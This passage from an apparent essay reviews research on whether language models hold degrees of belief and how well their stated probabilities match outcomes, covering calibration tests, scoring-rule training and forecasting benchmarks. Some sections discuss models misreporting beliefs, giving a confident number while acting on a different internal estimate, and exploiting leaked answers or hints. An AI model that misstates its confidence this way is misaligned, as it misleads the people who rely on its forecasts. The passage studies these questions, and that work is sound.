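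*AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives Dennett's condition for attributing beliefs to a system, which is that doing so must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does. A thermometer doesn't meet this condition. The expansion of a liquid explains everything it does, so we have no need to say that it believes it is 19 degrees and wants to tell us so. But nobody can use a list of a language model's billions of internal numbers to work out whether it will accept a bet on the bill. If "it believes to degree 0.7 that the bill will pass" lets us predict this, along with what the model will advise and how it will respond to other odds, an interpretationist has good reason to say that the model has this belief.

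Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a difficulty for this approach in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). A chatbot acts only by writing text, which at first glance isn't well suited to complex action. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking for text that amounts to a decision, such as whether to screen a patient for a disease.

### Whether a model's actions reveal more than its number

Yamin and colleagues ask models for a probability and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same case. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 60 of them have it, so the number is perfectly calibrated. When we ask for a diagnosis, the model diagnoses the disease in 80 of the patients. If the number reflects all the model's information about who is ill, about 24 of those 80 and 36 of the other 120 should have the disease. If 40 of the 80 and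 20 of the 120 have it instead, the model could distinguish between patients to whom it gave the same number.

In symbols, once we know the stated probability p, the action a should tell us nothing more about the outcome θ, which is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not:

P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p)

This test doesn't check whether p is accurate. It also assumes nothing about how heavily the model weighs a missed diagnosis or a false alarm, except that the weight depends only on the action and the outcome.

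A model that wrote random numbers and made random decisions would pass, because its actions would reveal nothing. So Yamin and colleagues add a *monotonicity* test, which checks whether the decisions change with the numbers. As the stated probability rises, the model should shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. For each action a, let d_a be its value when the patient is ill minus its value when the patient is healthy, and let q_a(p) be how often the model takes that action when its stated probability is p. Then for any p lower than p′,

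Σ_a q_a(p) × d_a ≤ Σ_a q_a(p′) × d_a

The models in the study could rule the disease out, defer the decision or diagnose it. Suppose d_a is 0, 0.5 and 1 for these actions, respectively. If a model that states a probability of 20% rules the disease out in 60% of cases, defers in 30% and diagnoses it in 10%, the sum is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25. If the percentages are 20%, 40% and 40% when it states 50%, the sum is 0.6. The sum rises with the stated probability, which is consistent with the test. The researchers don't have to know the values of d_a, because a program searches for any set of values that makes the sum rise across the whole range of stated probabilities.

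Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests if and only if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a nearly rational agent whose beliefs are the stated probabilities. "Nearly" allows for some randomness in the agent's choices. No stricter test is possible without looking inside the model or assuming something about its preferences.

They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort. Two of the medical settings used real data, on heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probability models that a specialist had built of the causes of fever and crying in children. Each setting had 200 cases with five repetitions.

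The stated probabilities failed the independence test in all 16 combinations of model and setting. To measure how much this mattered, the researchers predicted the outcomes from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error, and the average monotonicity margin. The margin is the smallest rise in the sum above from one group of stated probabilities to the next, so a negative margin means that monotonicity fails.

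| Setting | Reduction in error from adding the action | Monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 16.3% | 0.099 |
| Diabetes | 7.7% | 0.010 |
| Crying | 5.2% | 0.118 |
| Fever | 2.1% | 0.073 |

Llama accounts for almost all of the diabetes figure. Its actions reduced the error there by about 30%, compared with less than 1% for the others. Across all four settings, the average reduction was 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. The monotonicity results were better, with a margin clearly above zero in nine of the 16 combinations of model and setting and clearly below zero in only one, Llama on fever.

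Yamin and colleagues also recalibrated the stated probabilities. The recalibrated probabilities still failed the independence test, as expected, because recalibration adds no information.

A model can fail the test without holding anything back. Suppose its degree of belief is 20% for some patients and 40% for others, but random variation leads it to write 30% for many patients in both groups. Its decisions will then reveal a difference between patients who were given the same number, even if every number was an honest attempt. A model that misreported its beliefs would pass if it always acted in line with the false numbers, so Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to a failure to falsify the report than to proof of it.

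### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for noise by treating the degree of belief as a hidden quantity, z, which each answer reflects imperfectly. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

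For every case, each model answered 16 different prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, once as a number and twice as a choice between categories. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented four decision problems in three ways each. For example, the following instructions should all lead to the same decision:

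- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Assume that missing a case is twice as costly as screening a healthy patient.
- Consider a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

Smolin and Wilder assume that the probability of a "yes" decision rises with z according to the formula

ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z))

with a separate α and a separate positive β for each decision prompt. If α is 2.77 and β is 4, the model is equally likely to answer yes or no when z is one third. It says yes only 6% of the time when z is 0.2, but 94% of the time when z is 0.5.

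Smolin and Wilder estimated these constants on some of the cases and tested the method on new ones. They inferred z from a model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the three answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for chance, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Neither a second hidden quantity nor a more flexible formula improved them. For the best models, the method also worked well on domains and types of decision prompt that Smolin and Wilder had left out when estimating the constants.

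A single stated probability predicted almost as well as all the other answers together. For the best models, its improvement over chance was more than 90% of theirs. For instance, if the other answers rank 94% of pairs correctly and the stated probability ranks 90% correctly, where chance is 50%, the share is 40/44, or 91%.

This is the best evidence so far that when a capable model states "70%", the number reflects something that also governs its decisions. The imitator in the opening example, whose number was unconnected to anything else it did, would have failed. The capable models also came close to passing Yamin and colleagues' independence test when z was used in place of a single stated number.

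But these results cover only single decisions about yes-or-no questions. The prompts also asked for reasoning before the answer, so a model could have written out an estimate each time and compared it with the threshold in the prompt. That would still be acting on a probability, as a careful person might, but the behavior might not carry over to decisions a model makes without first writing an estimate.

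### When decisions depend on the framing

Weaker models made different decisions when the same choice came in different forms. They often required a higher probability before acting if the prompt presented the choice as a bet. A model might therefore give an event a 60% chance but turn down a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, although accepting would gain 0.8 points on average.

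Smolin and Wilder argue that such a model still has a degree of belief about the event, because its decisions in every framing varied systematically with the same hidden quantity. On their account, weaker models have degrees of belief but don't translate them consistently into numbers and decisions. They add that a reluctance to bet could come from caution about risk. The effects had largely disappeared in the strongest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For weaker models, it seems safer to rely on the order of their stated probabilities than on the exact values.

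A model can also act consistently but explain its actions badly. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four families of models choose between two options, such as drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients would keep taking them. They fitted a simple formula to each model's choices, and it correctly predicted about 80% of new choices. But the factor the model named as most important was also the most important in the formula only 61% of the time. Errors in the formula may explain some of this gap. Still, if a model writes that a bill has a 70% chance because its sponsor is popular, the number may be a better guide to the model's behaviour than the reason.

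### Confidence signals inside models

If a model has a degree of belief, its confidence ought to affect whether it answers a question. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured confidence both by the token probability of the chosen answer, adjusted for calibration, and by a rating that the model gave separately after reading the question and its own answer. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer.

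OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. When it was given the option to decline, it declined 56.6% of them and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. It declined more often when its earlier confidence had been low, and it was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%. Earlier confidence predicted these decisions much better than question difficulty did.

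In all four models, the stated rating helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. But the rating was worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. This result illustrates the difference between accuracy and sincerity. A stated confidence can reflect something that influences a model's behaviour even if another measure better predicts whether the answer is correct.

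The stated ratings and the token-based measure were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, a probe that used the model's internal state just before it answered explained 39% of the variation in the stated ratings and 58% of the variation in the token-based measure. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures capture only part of a richer internal state.

They also altered that state directly. They took the average difference between Gemma's internal numbers in high-confidence and low-confidence cases, and added or subtracted it while the model processed new questions. The model declined 66.5% of the questions with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. So the internal state affects whether the model answers.

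It is less certain that the researchers changed only confidence. They picked the high- and low-confidence cases partly by how close the model came to declining, so they may also have changed its general tendency to decline. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence from declining towards the real answers. But the model chose whichever option had the highest token probability, so a large enough shift would change its decision almost by definition.

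Other internal signals have less effect on what models write. Goel and colleagues gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems in which they had replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. A probe could detect the error almost perfectly, but it could hardly predict whether the model's final answer would be wrong. When the models had to state their confidence, they almost always gave one of two values, and their answers were wrong about equally often with either value. In Herrmann and Levinstein's terms, the representation was accurate, but there was little sign that the models used it.

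A single probability may also leave out how firmly a model holds a belief. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes to study this in 12 models. They define a belief's *stability* as the share of other statements, among those the model doesn't reject, that it could take as given without dropping the belief.

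A belief's probability typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more on average when someone repeatedly challenged the model. If a model gives two claims a probability of 70%, the same objection may therefore change those probabilities by very different amounts.

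A probe learns from statements that people have labelled true or false, and Yamin and colleagues warn that these labels bring in outside information. The probe's output may therefore partly reflect the probe itself rather than a belief of the model.

### Whether successful prediction is enough

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that language models have beliefs. Their formula shows that one number can summarize many of a model's answers, but it doesn't show that the number is a belief, just as predicting a character's lines doesn't show that the actor shares the character's opinions.

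The strength of this reply depends on what else one thinks a belief requires. *AI Wellbeing* distinguishes *pure* interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs if we can interpret it as having them, from *supplemented* versions, which add further conditions. Hofweber and colleagues set a different kind of condition, that a belief should aim at truth, and predicting a model's decisions can't show whether the model meets it. Keeling and Street argue that researchers have in mind real mental states that cause behaviour, of the same kind that people have. Kumaran and colleagues' intervention is some evidence that something in the model causes its behaviour, but not that this cause resembles a human mental state.

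The comparison with an actor suggests a way to test part of the disagreement. We can tell an actor's beliefs from the character's because the actor behaves differently offstage. If a model gave 70% in every conversation about the bill, but its internal state indicated 40% and it acted on 40% whenever it had a strong incentive to be right, we should say the 70% was a performance. If no such difference appeared anywhere, I think calling the model's forecasts a performance would mean little. Nobody has searched widely enough to rule out such differences. For someone deciding whether to rely on a forecast, it matters more whether these differences exist than whether the underlying state counts as a belief.

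### Which entity holds the belief

If there is a belief, it isn't obvious what holds that belief. One candidate is the *weights*, the fixed numbers that training produces and every conversation with the model uses. Another is a single conversation, meaning the weights together with the text so far. Some philosophers have proposed something in between, such as a persona the model adopts.

Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's belief depends on the conversation. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each domain. The reasoning did not have to end in a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to a single case. A model's stated probabilities also predicted its decisions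 better when both followed the same reasoning. Probabilities that followed different reasoning about the same case still helped predict the decisions, so the beliefs in different conversations had a good deal in common.

Suppose we ask the model about our bill in several new conversations. In one, it focuses its reasoning on a hostile committee chair and answers 60%. In another, it focuses on the support of the majority's leaders and answers 80%. Each number may accurately report the state the model reached in that conversation, while the average over many conversations is better evidence about the weights. This weakens Keeling and Street's objection that a stated number is partly a matter of chance. Some of the scatter arises because the model reaches different conclusions in different conversations, and only the rest looks like noise in the report.

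Asking a model for a second opinion in the same conversation mostly shows how noisy its report is, because the earlier reasoning is still part of the text. Asking in new conversations shows how much the answer depends on the reasoning the model happened to produce.

A calibration record usually combines answers from many short conversations, so it describes the weights with a particular prompt and settings. If a user gives the model a dozen documents about the bill and discusses them at length before asking for a probability, the answer may sincerely report what that conversation supports. However, the record may not cover answers given after a conversation like that.

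## How well models' stated probabilities match outcomes

*ConfidenceBench*, a set of 200 multiple-choice questions, treats a model's stated probability as the model's degree of belief that its answer is right. One question of this kind asks the model to multiply the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and round the result to the nearest whole number. The answer is always 85, so if a model chooses 85 and says it is 70% sure, the 70% can't be a frequency with which something is true of those square roots.

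A model can reasonably give its answer to a math problem a probability of 70%, because it may have made a mistake in its calculation. This is strictly incoherent, since the laws of probability give every mathematical truth a probability of 1, but we can still count how often the model makes mistakes over many answers.

### Early results

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models could learn to predict whether their own answers were correct, and Lin and colleagues showed that a model could express calibrated confidence in words. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the model's token probabilities closely matched its share of right answers before the training that made it an assistant, but less closely afterwards. A likely reason is that this training rewards the answer people prefer, and a model can earn that reward by putting nearly all its probability on one answer, even when that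 answer is doubtful.

Fine-tuned models can still write out a probability when asked. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that these written probabilities were often better calibrated than the same models' token probabilities (recounted in Grimbly, 2026, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*). They were still not very well calibrated. Xiong and colleagues tested several ways of asking and found that models often stated probabilities that were too high, although more capable models did better.

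### Newer models on batteries

Later models have also been overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. People usually show the same pattern.

*ConfidenceBench* asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each of its questions three times. The questions were split equally among spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, recall of single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% can expect a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best,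 with 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367, and four other models did worse than the guesser.

These scores depend heavily on how often each model is right. Each model in a battery gives probabilities for its own answers, so base-rate uncertainty differs between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so giving a probability of 82.7% for every answer would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score was only 0.040 better.

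A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, was right 70.5% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.105. Always saying 70.5% would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's probabilities lowered the score by 0.103. Only part of that improvement came from recognizing that some kinds of question were harder than others, because stating the volunteer's actual success rate for each of the four kinds would have scored 0.157. Gemini had almost the same Brier score, but the volunteer was much better at judging which answers to trust.

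### Judging a task before trying it

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming problems before attempting it, when they had no reasoning to look back at. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model's average estimate was higher than the share of problems it solved, although most models gave higher probabilities to the problems they could solve.

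In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine problems, one at a time. The model could decline a problem or accept it, earning $1 for solving it and losing $1 for failing. The researchers chose the problems so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, but those probabilities were too high, so the decisions were poor.

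All the models stayed overconfident even after seeing their own failures. Some, including the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, became much choosier and earned more. On longer programming tasks, the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

For the short problems, Barkan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it, so that a model couldn't solve a problem before estimating its chance of success. People who leave reasoning on may get better estimates. But on the longer tasks, the reasoning models' estimates were no better than those of the other models.

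### Training a model on a proper scoring rule

Wang and colleagues looked at the probabilities that three small open models gave for their answers to mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of these probabilities were below 50%, and the models used the same few high numbers for right and wrong answers.

One remedy is to train the model with a proper scoring rule. The model writes an answer and a probability c that the answer is right. A program marks the answer with z, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and gives the model a reward of

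z − (c − z)²

The second part is the Brier penalty. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − (c − p)² − p × (1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated probability, c, equals p, the probability that its answer is correct. That expected reward is p², so the model also gains by being right more often. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get the best possible reward every time by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a probability of 0%.

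Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics problems, then tested it on eight sets of mathematics questions and eight sets of other questions, mostly on general knowledge and reading.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other questions | Right answers, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 47% | 59% |
| Reward for right answers only | 32% | 52% | 64% |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 14% | 31% | 65% |
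| The same, after a preparatory stage | 9% | 18% | 67% |

Rewarding only right answers made the model better at mathematics but hardly changed its calibration there, and made its calibration worse on other kinds of question. The Brier penalty improved calibration a lot, but calibration error was still about twice as large on other kinds of question as on mathematics, so the model had learned partly about its own reliability and partly about mathematics problems.

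The preparatory stage deals with a weakness of this kind of training, which is that a model learns only from the numbers it happens to write. If π_i is the probability that it writes number i, u_i is the expected reward for that number and ū is its average reward, then the push towards number i is

π_i × (u_i − ū)

If a model has a 30% chance of being right but writes "30%" in only one of every thousand answers, training pushes it only very slightly towards writing that number, however accurate it would be.

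To get around this, Wang and colleagues first showed the model examples that covered the whole scale. They collected 50 answers to each question and scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Each answer's target was the average of its own score and the share of the 50 that were right. If 20 of the 50 were right, each right answer got a target of 0.7 and each wrong one 0.2. The average target is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is the correct probability for that question.

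*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward on factual questions. The ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model with the same accuracy could also get a low ECE by stating 35.8% for every answer, but its Brier score would be 0.230. The trained model scored 0.166, so it had also learned to give higher probabilities to answers that were more likely to be right.

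Such training can also fail. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) taught a small model to state the share of its repeated answers that were right. The preregistered plan used only questions the model usually got right, to avoid teaching it false answers, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence targets. After training, the model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

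In an unplanned step, Cacioli then added the questions the model usually got wrong. This time the model learned to say either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it said 5% and 77% when it said 95%. Those numbers are badly calibrated but far more useful than the untrained model's, which were almost all near the top of the scale. The model also answered fewer questions correctly than before.

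Real events are harder to train on than questions with known answers. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, points out that a model that correctly puts the chance of rolling a six at one in six may get a worse reward for a single roll than a model that says 100%. Levy therefore trained small models to match prices, rather than outcomes, on the betting site Polymarket. A model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This shows that the model learned to agree with the market, which is good evidence of accuracy only where the market is accurate.

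### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Users who can't retrain a model can still correct its probabilities. *Temperature scaling* divides the model's token scores by a constant before the program turns them into probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues chose the constant that gave the lowest ECE on 1,000 questions, then ran their experiments on 1,000 others. The separation matters because a correction tends to look better on the answers used to choose it than on new ones.

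*Platt scaling* has two constants, a and b, and also works on written probabilities. It turns a probability p into a corrected probability p′ by the formula

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

With a = −1 and b = 0.5, for example, 90% becomes 52% and 99% becomes 79%.

Grimbly tested corrections of this kind on models that performed badly. The study gave open models with up to 32 billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions in English and in 16 African languages. In the African languages, the average ECE of the token probabilities was 0.43. Platt scaling, fitted separately for each model and language on half of the questions, reduced it to about 0.05 on the other half and reduced the error of the written probabilities to 0.04.

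The correction calibrated the probabilities but didn't make them much more useful. As long as b is positive, Platt scaling leaves the answers in the same order, so it can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher token probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time in English but only 60% of the time in the African languages, where 50% is chance. For written probabilities, the figures were 71% and 54%.

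Suppose a health service lets a model answer only the questions on which it is most confident and passes the rest to a person. To keep the error rate no higher than the model's rate in English, the service could let it answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. The correction left this share almost unchanged. The share would have been 51% if the model had given the same answers but been more confident in every correct answer than in every wrong one.

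It isn't clear how much of the calibration gap between English and the African languages is due to language. The models got only half as many questions right in the African languages, and their confidence was also a poor guide on the hardest English questions, so difficulty may explain part of the gap. When Grimbly compared questions that were equally hard in English, most of the gap remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages. Whatever the cause, users can't infer much about a model's calibration in Wolof or Ewe from its good calibration in English.

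### When the wording changes

Rewording a question without changing its meaning shouldn't change the model's confidence. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 models, mostly from 2024. Most of the methods gave fairly steady confidence scores when the researchers reworded the prompt and when the model gave the same answer in different words.

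The methods did worse when the meaning of the answer changed. If a model answers "Paris" on one run and "Lyon" on another, at most one answer is right, but many methods gave both similar confidence. Confidence assigned this way measures how hard the question is, regardless of what the model answered.

Xia and colleagues used a simulation to show that ordinary tests can miss this fault. They gave each question a different difficulty and simulated a forecaster that ignored the answer and stated the chance that an average answer to the question would be right. This forecaster had an ECE of 0.01 and ranked a right answer above a wrong one 83% of the time. It could tell easy questions from hard ones, but it gave every answer to the same question the same probability, so it couldn't help someone choose between them.

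The reassuring results about wording come from factual questions, and a model's forecasts may be more sensitive to the prompt's wording. Andrews and Sarkar found that an irrelevant remark in the prompt could make a model's probabilities for stock returns much less coherent.

### Models against expert forecasters

The evidence on forecasts of future events comes from track records, which have changed quickly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared models with people on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models had better Brier scores than the site's crowd seemed to have, but much worse scores than a group of experts.

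The main public comparison of models with human forecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the research group Epoch AI, some of its questions come from prediction markets, and a program writes the others from databases on subjects such as conflicts and share prices. Forecasters give their probabilities before anyone knows the answers. An earlier post by the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put superforecasters ahead of the best model by 0.017 on the Brier score and estimated that models would match them in November 2026.

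AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives the standings after early July 2026. The top system came from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically level with the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. On the questions from databases, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in the preliminary ranking.

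"Statistically level" means that the data don't rule out equal accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for the others. One side could still be slightly better, with too few resolved questions for the test to show it. The institute says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

A more serious problem is that the superforecasters, who made their predictions in 2024, answered none of the same questions as the latest models. To compare the two groups, the institute has to estimate how difficult each set of questions was, and it accepts that this estimate becomes less reliable every year. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection more sharply. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

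On market questions, entrants can see the market's current price, so a system that copied it would do well. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, compared each entrant with the price it had received. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had done worse than the price. None had clearly beaten it after Dominus allowed for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Parity on these questions may therefore partly mean that both sides stayed near the same price.

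Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026 ordinary models had almost caught up with the crowd on Metaculus but were still far behind the site's professional forecasters. That comparison left out systems built specially for forecasting, such as Cassi's, so it doesn't contradict the more favourable July standings.

### Four models and the World Cup

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) compares four models with a betting market on the tournament's 104 matches. Before each match, the models searched the web and gave probabilities for each team winning and for a draw. The researchers calculated the market's probabilities from bookmakers' odds.

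With three possible results, the Brier score adds up three squared differences and can reach 2. For Brazil against Norway, one model gave Brazil 55%, a draw 25% and Norway 20%. Norway won, so the penalty was

0.55² + 0.25² + 0.80² = 1.005

If Brazil had won, it would have been 0.305. Giving each result one-third always scores 0.667.

Ding and colleagues also report the *log loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the result that happened. Multiplying the difference between two forecasters' log losses by the number of matches gives the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. The last column of the table is calculated this way.

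| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss | Evidence from all 104 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.4688 | 0.807 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 1.1 to 1 for Claude |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 1.5 to 1 for Grok |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 2.1 to 1 for the market |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 3.9 to 1 for the market |

No model had a better Brier score than the market, but two had a slightly better log loss. These gaps are far too small to show which forecaster was better. Even the largest, between Gemini and the market, is only about as much evidence as a single failed bill gave for choosing between Ann and Bob.

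The forecasters were hard to tell apart, even over a whole tournament, because they mostly agreed. All four models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities for a win by the first-named team had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's. GPT-5.5 mentioned the market in 92% of its forecasts and Gemini in only 12%, but Gemini's probabilities were still close to the market's.

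The models' favourites won more often than their stated probabilities implied, and Ding and colleagues conclude that all four models were underconfident. The ECEs ranged from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude. But with 104 forecasts spread over five to seven bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.08 to 0.10 by chance alone. All four models erred in the same direction, but this adds little evidence of underconfidence because they favoured the same teams. The market's favourites also won somewhat more often than their prices implied, so favourites may just have won unusually often that summer.

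The four models differed more in their imaginary bets than in their forecasting records. Claude referred to the market in every forecast but bet against the market's favourite 58% of the time, and lost 18% of its stakes. Grok bet against the favourite 5% of the time and gained 10%. Two models can therefore have nearly identical forecasting records even when one is a much worse guide to what to do.

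### Leaks

The World Cup study used future matches. Many other studies use past events so that researchers can score the answers immediately. Such a test is fair only if the model cannot know the outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways results can leak. The model's training data may include them, or the material the model reads before forecasting may contain later information.

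Limiting a search engine to old pages doesn't solve the second problem. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* explains that websites update articles after publication and that later events can influence search rankings. The researchers instead used fixed monthly copies of news sites and withheld everything published in the month before each question resolved. They also rewrote questions that gave away the answer. Without this step, training made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for hints.

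Even a few leaked answers can make a model look better at forecasting than it is. Suppose a model's Brier score would be 0.15 without leaks, but the answers to 10% of the questions have leaked, and it correctly gives those 0% or 100%. Its score improves to 0.135. That gain of 0.015 is nearly as large as the superforecasters' lead over the best model in the institute's earlier post. Leaks can also make a calibration curve look better, because the model will be right every time it uses the extreme probabilities.

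*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, by Li, Li and Cong (2026), tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, without web search. It treats events from 30 June 2025 onwards as unknown to the models, but it also lists three of the four Claude models as having training data that ends after that date, in one case in January 2026. Those models could have seen some of the results in training.

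There is little evidence that the Claude models were recalling results from their training data. If they had been, they should have done far better on questions about events from 2024 and before, whose results were much more likely to be in that data. Instead, they did slightly worse on those than on the later questions, where they scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always stating the base rate on the later questions would have scored 0.216.

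Live comparisons are preferable partly because answers can leak to a model when the questions have already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that the evidence for earlier claims of parity with superforecasters could have been affected by leaks or statistical noise. One of those claims rested on Brier scores of 0.108 for the AI system and 0.111 for the superforecasters, from only two rounds of already resolved questions.

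### Whose record it is

A model's record describes a set of weights used with a particular prompt, tools and settings, and changing any of these may change how well the model forecasts. *ConfidenceBench* ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort and found Brier scores of 0.141 at the lowest, 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at the highest. With 200 questions, differences of this size could be partly luck, but a user who changes the setting can't assume that the old record still applies.

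Changing the weights can matter more. In the Polymarket study, where lower scores are better, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same 34 questions about geopolitics. The sample is small, and across all subjects the newer version was only 0.009 worse. But someone who relied on Opus 4.1 for geopolitics and accepted the upgrade without checking might have ended up with a much worse forecaster.

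A family's reputation doesn't guarantee much either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse in *ConfidenceBench* than Google's older 2.5 models.

The language model is just one component of a system such as Cassi's. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, filters the results, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. Cassi changed parts of this process between January and July 2026. Each change arguably created a new forecaster, though the company's name on the leaderboard stayed the same.

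New models also replace old ones quickly. *ConfidenceBench* appeared in July 2026, and the newest Claude model it included was Opus 4.6, but the World Cup study had already started using Opus 4.8 in June. ForecastBench takes 50 days to place a new system on its main leaderboard. Our question about the bill takes nine months to resolve, so by the time a model has a good record on questions like that, most users will have moved on to its successor.

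Human forecasters also change as they learn, get tired and lose interest, and nobody can restore a superforecaster to the state she was in two years ago. A developer who keeps a model's weights, however, can run them again with the same prompt. In this respect, a model can be a more stable forecaster than any person.

A model can also answer thousands of questions in a day, so its developer can test each new version on the day of its release, before anyone relies on it. Measuring an error rate of 1% well takes about 4,200 claims, and a person who made 100 forecasts a year would need 42 years to collect that many.

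This advantage is smaller for real forecasts. The model can make its 4,200 predictions in a day, but the events still take time to resolve, and many of them may depend on the same few elections or market movements. The tester also can't reuse last year's questions for this year's model, since the answers may now be in its training data. A practical compromise is to ask a new model many questions that resolve within weeks, which produces a record quickly but limits it to short-term events.

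### Whether calibration on batteries carries over to forecasts

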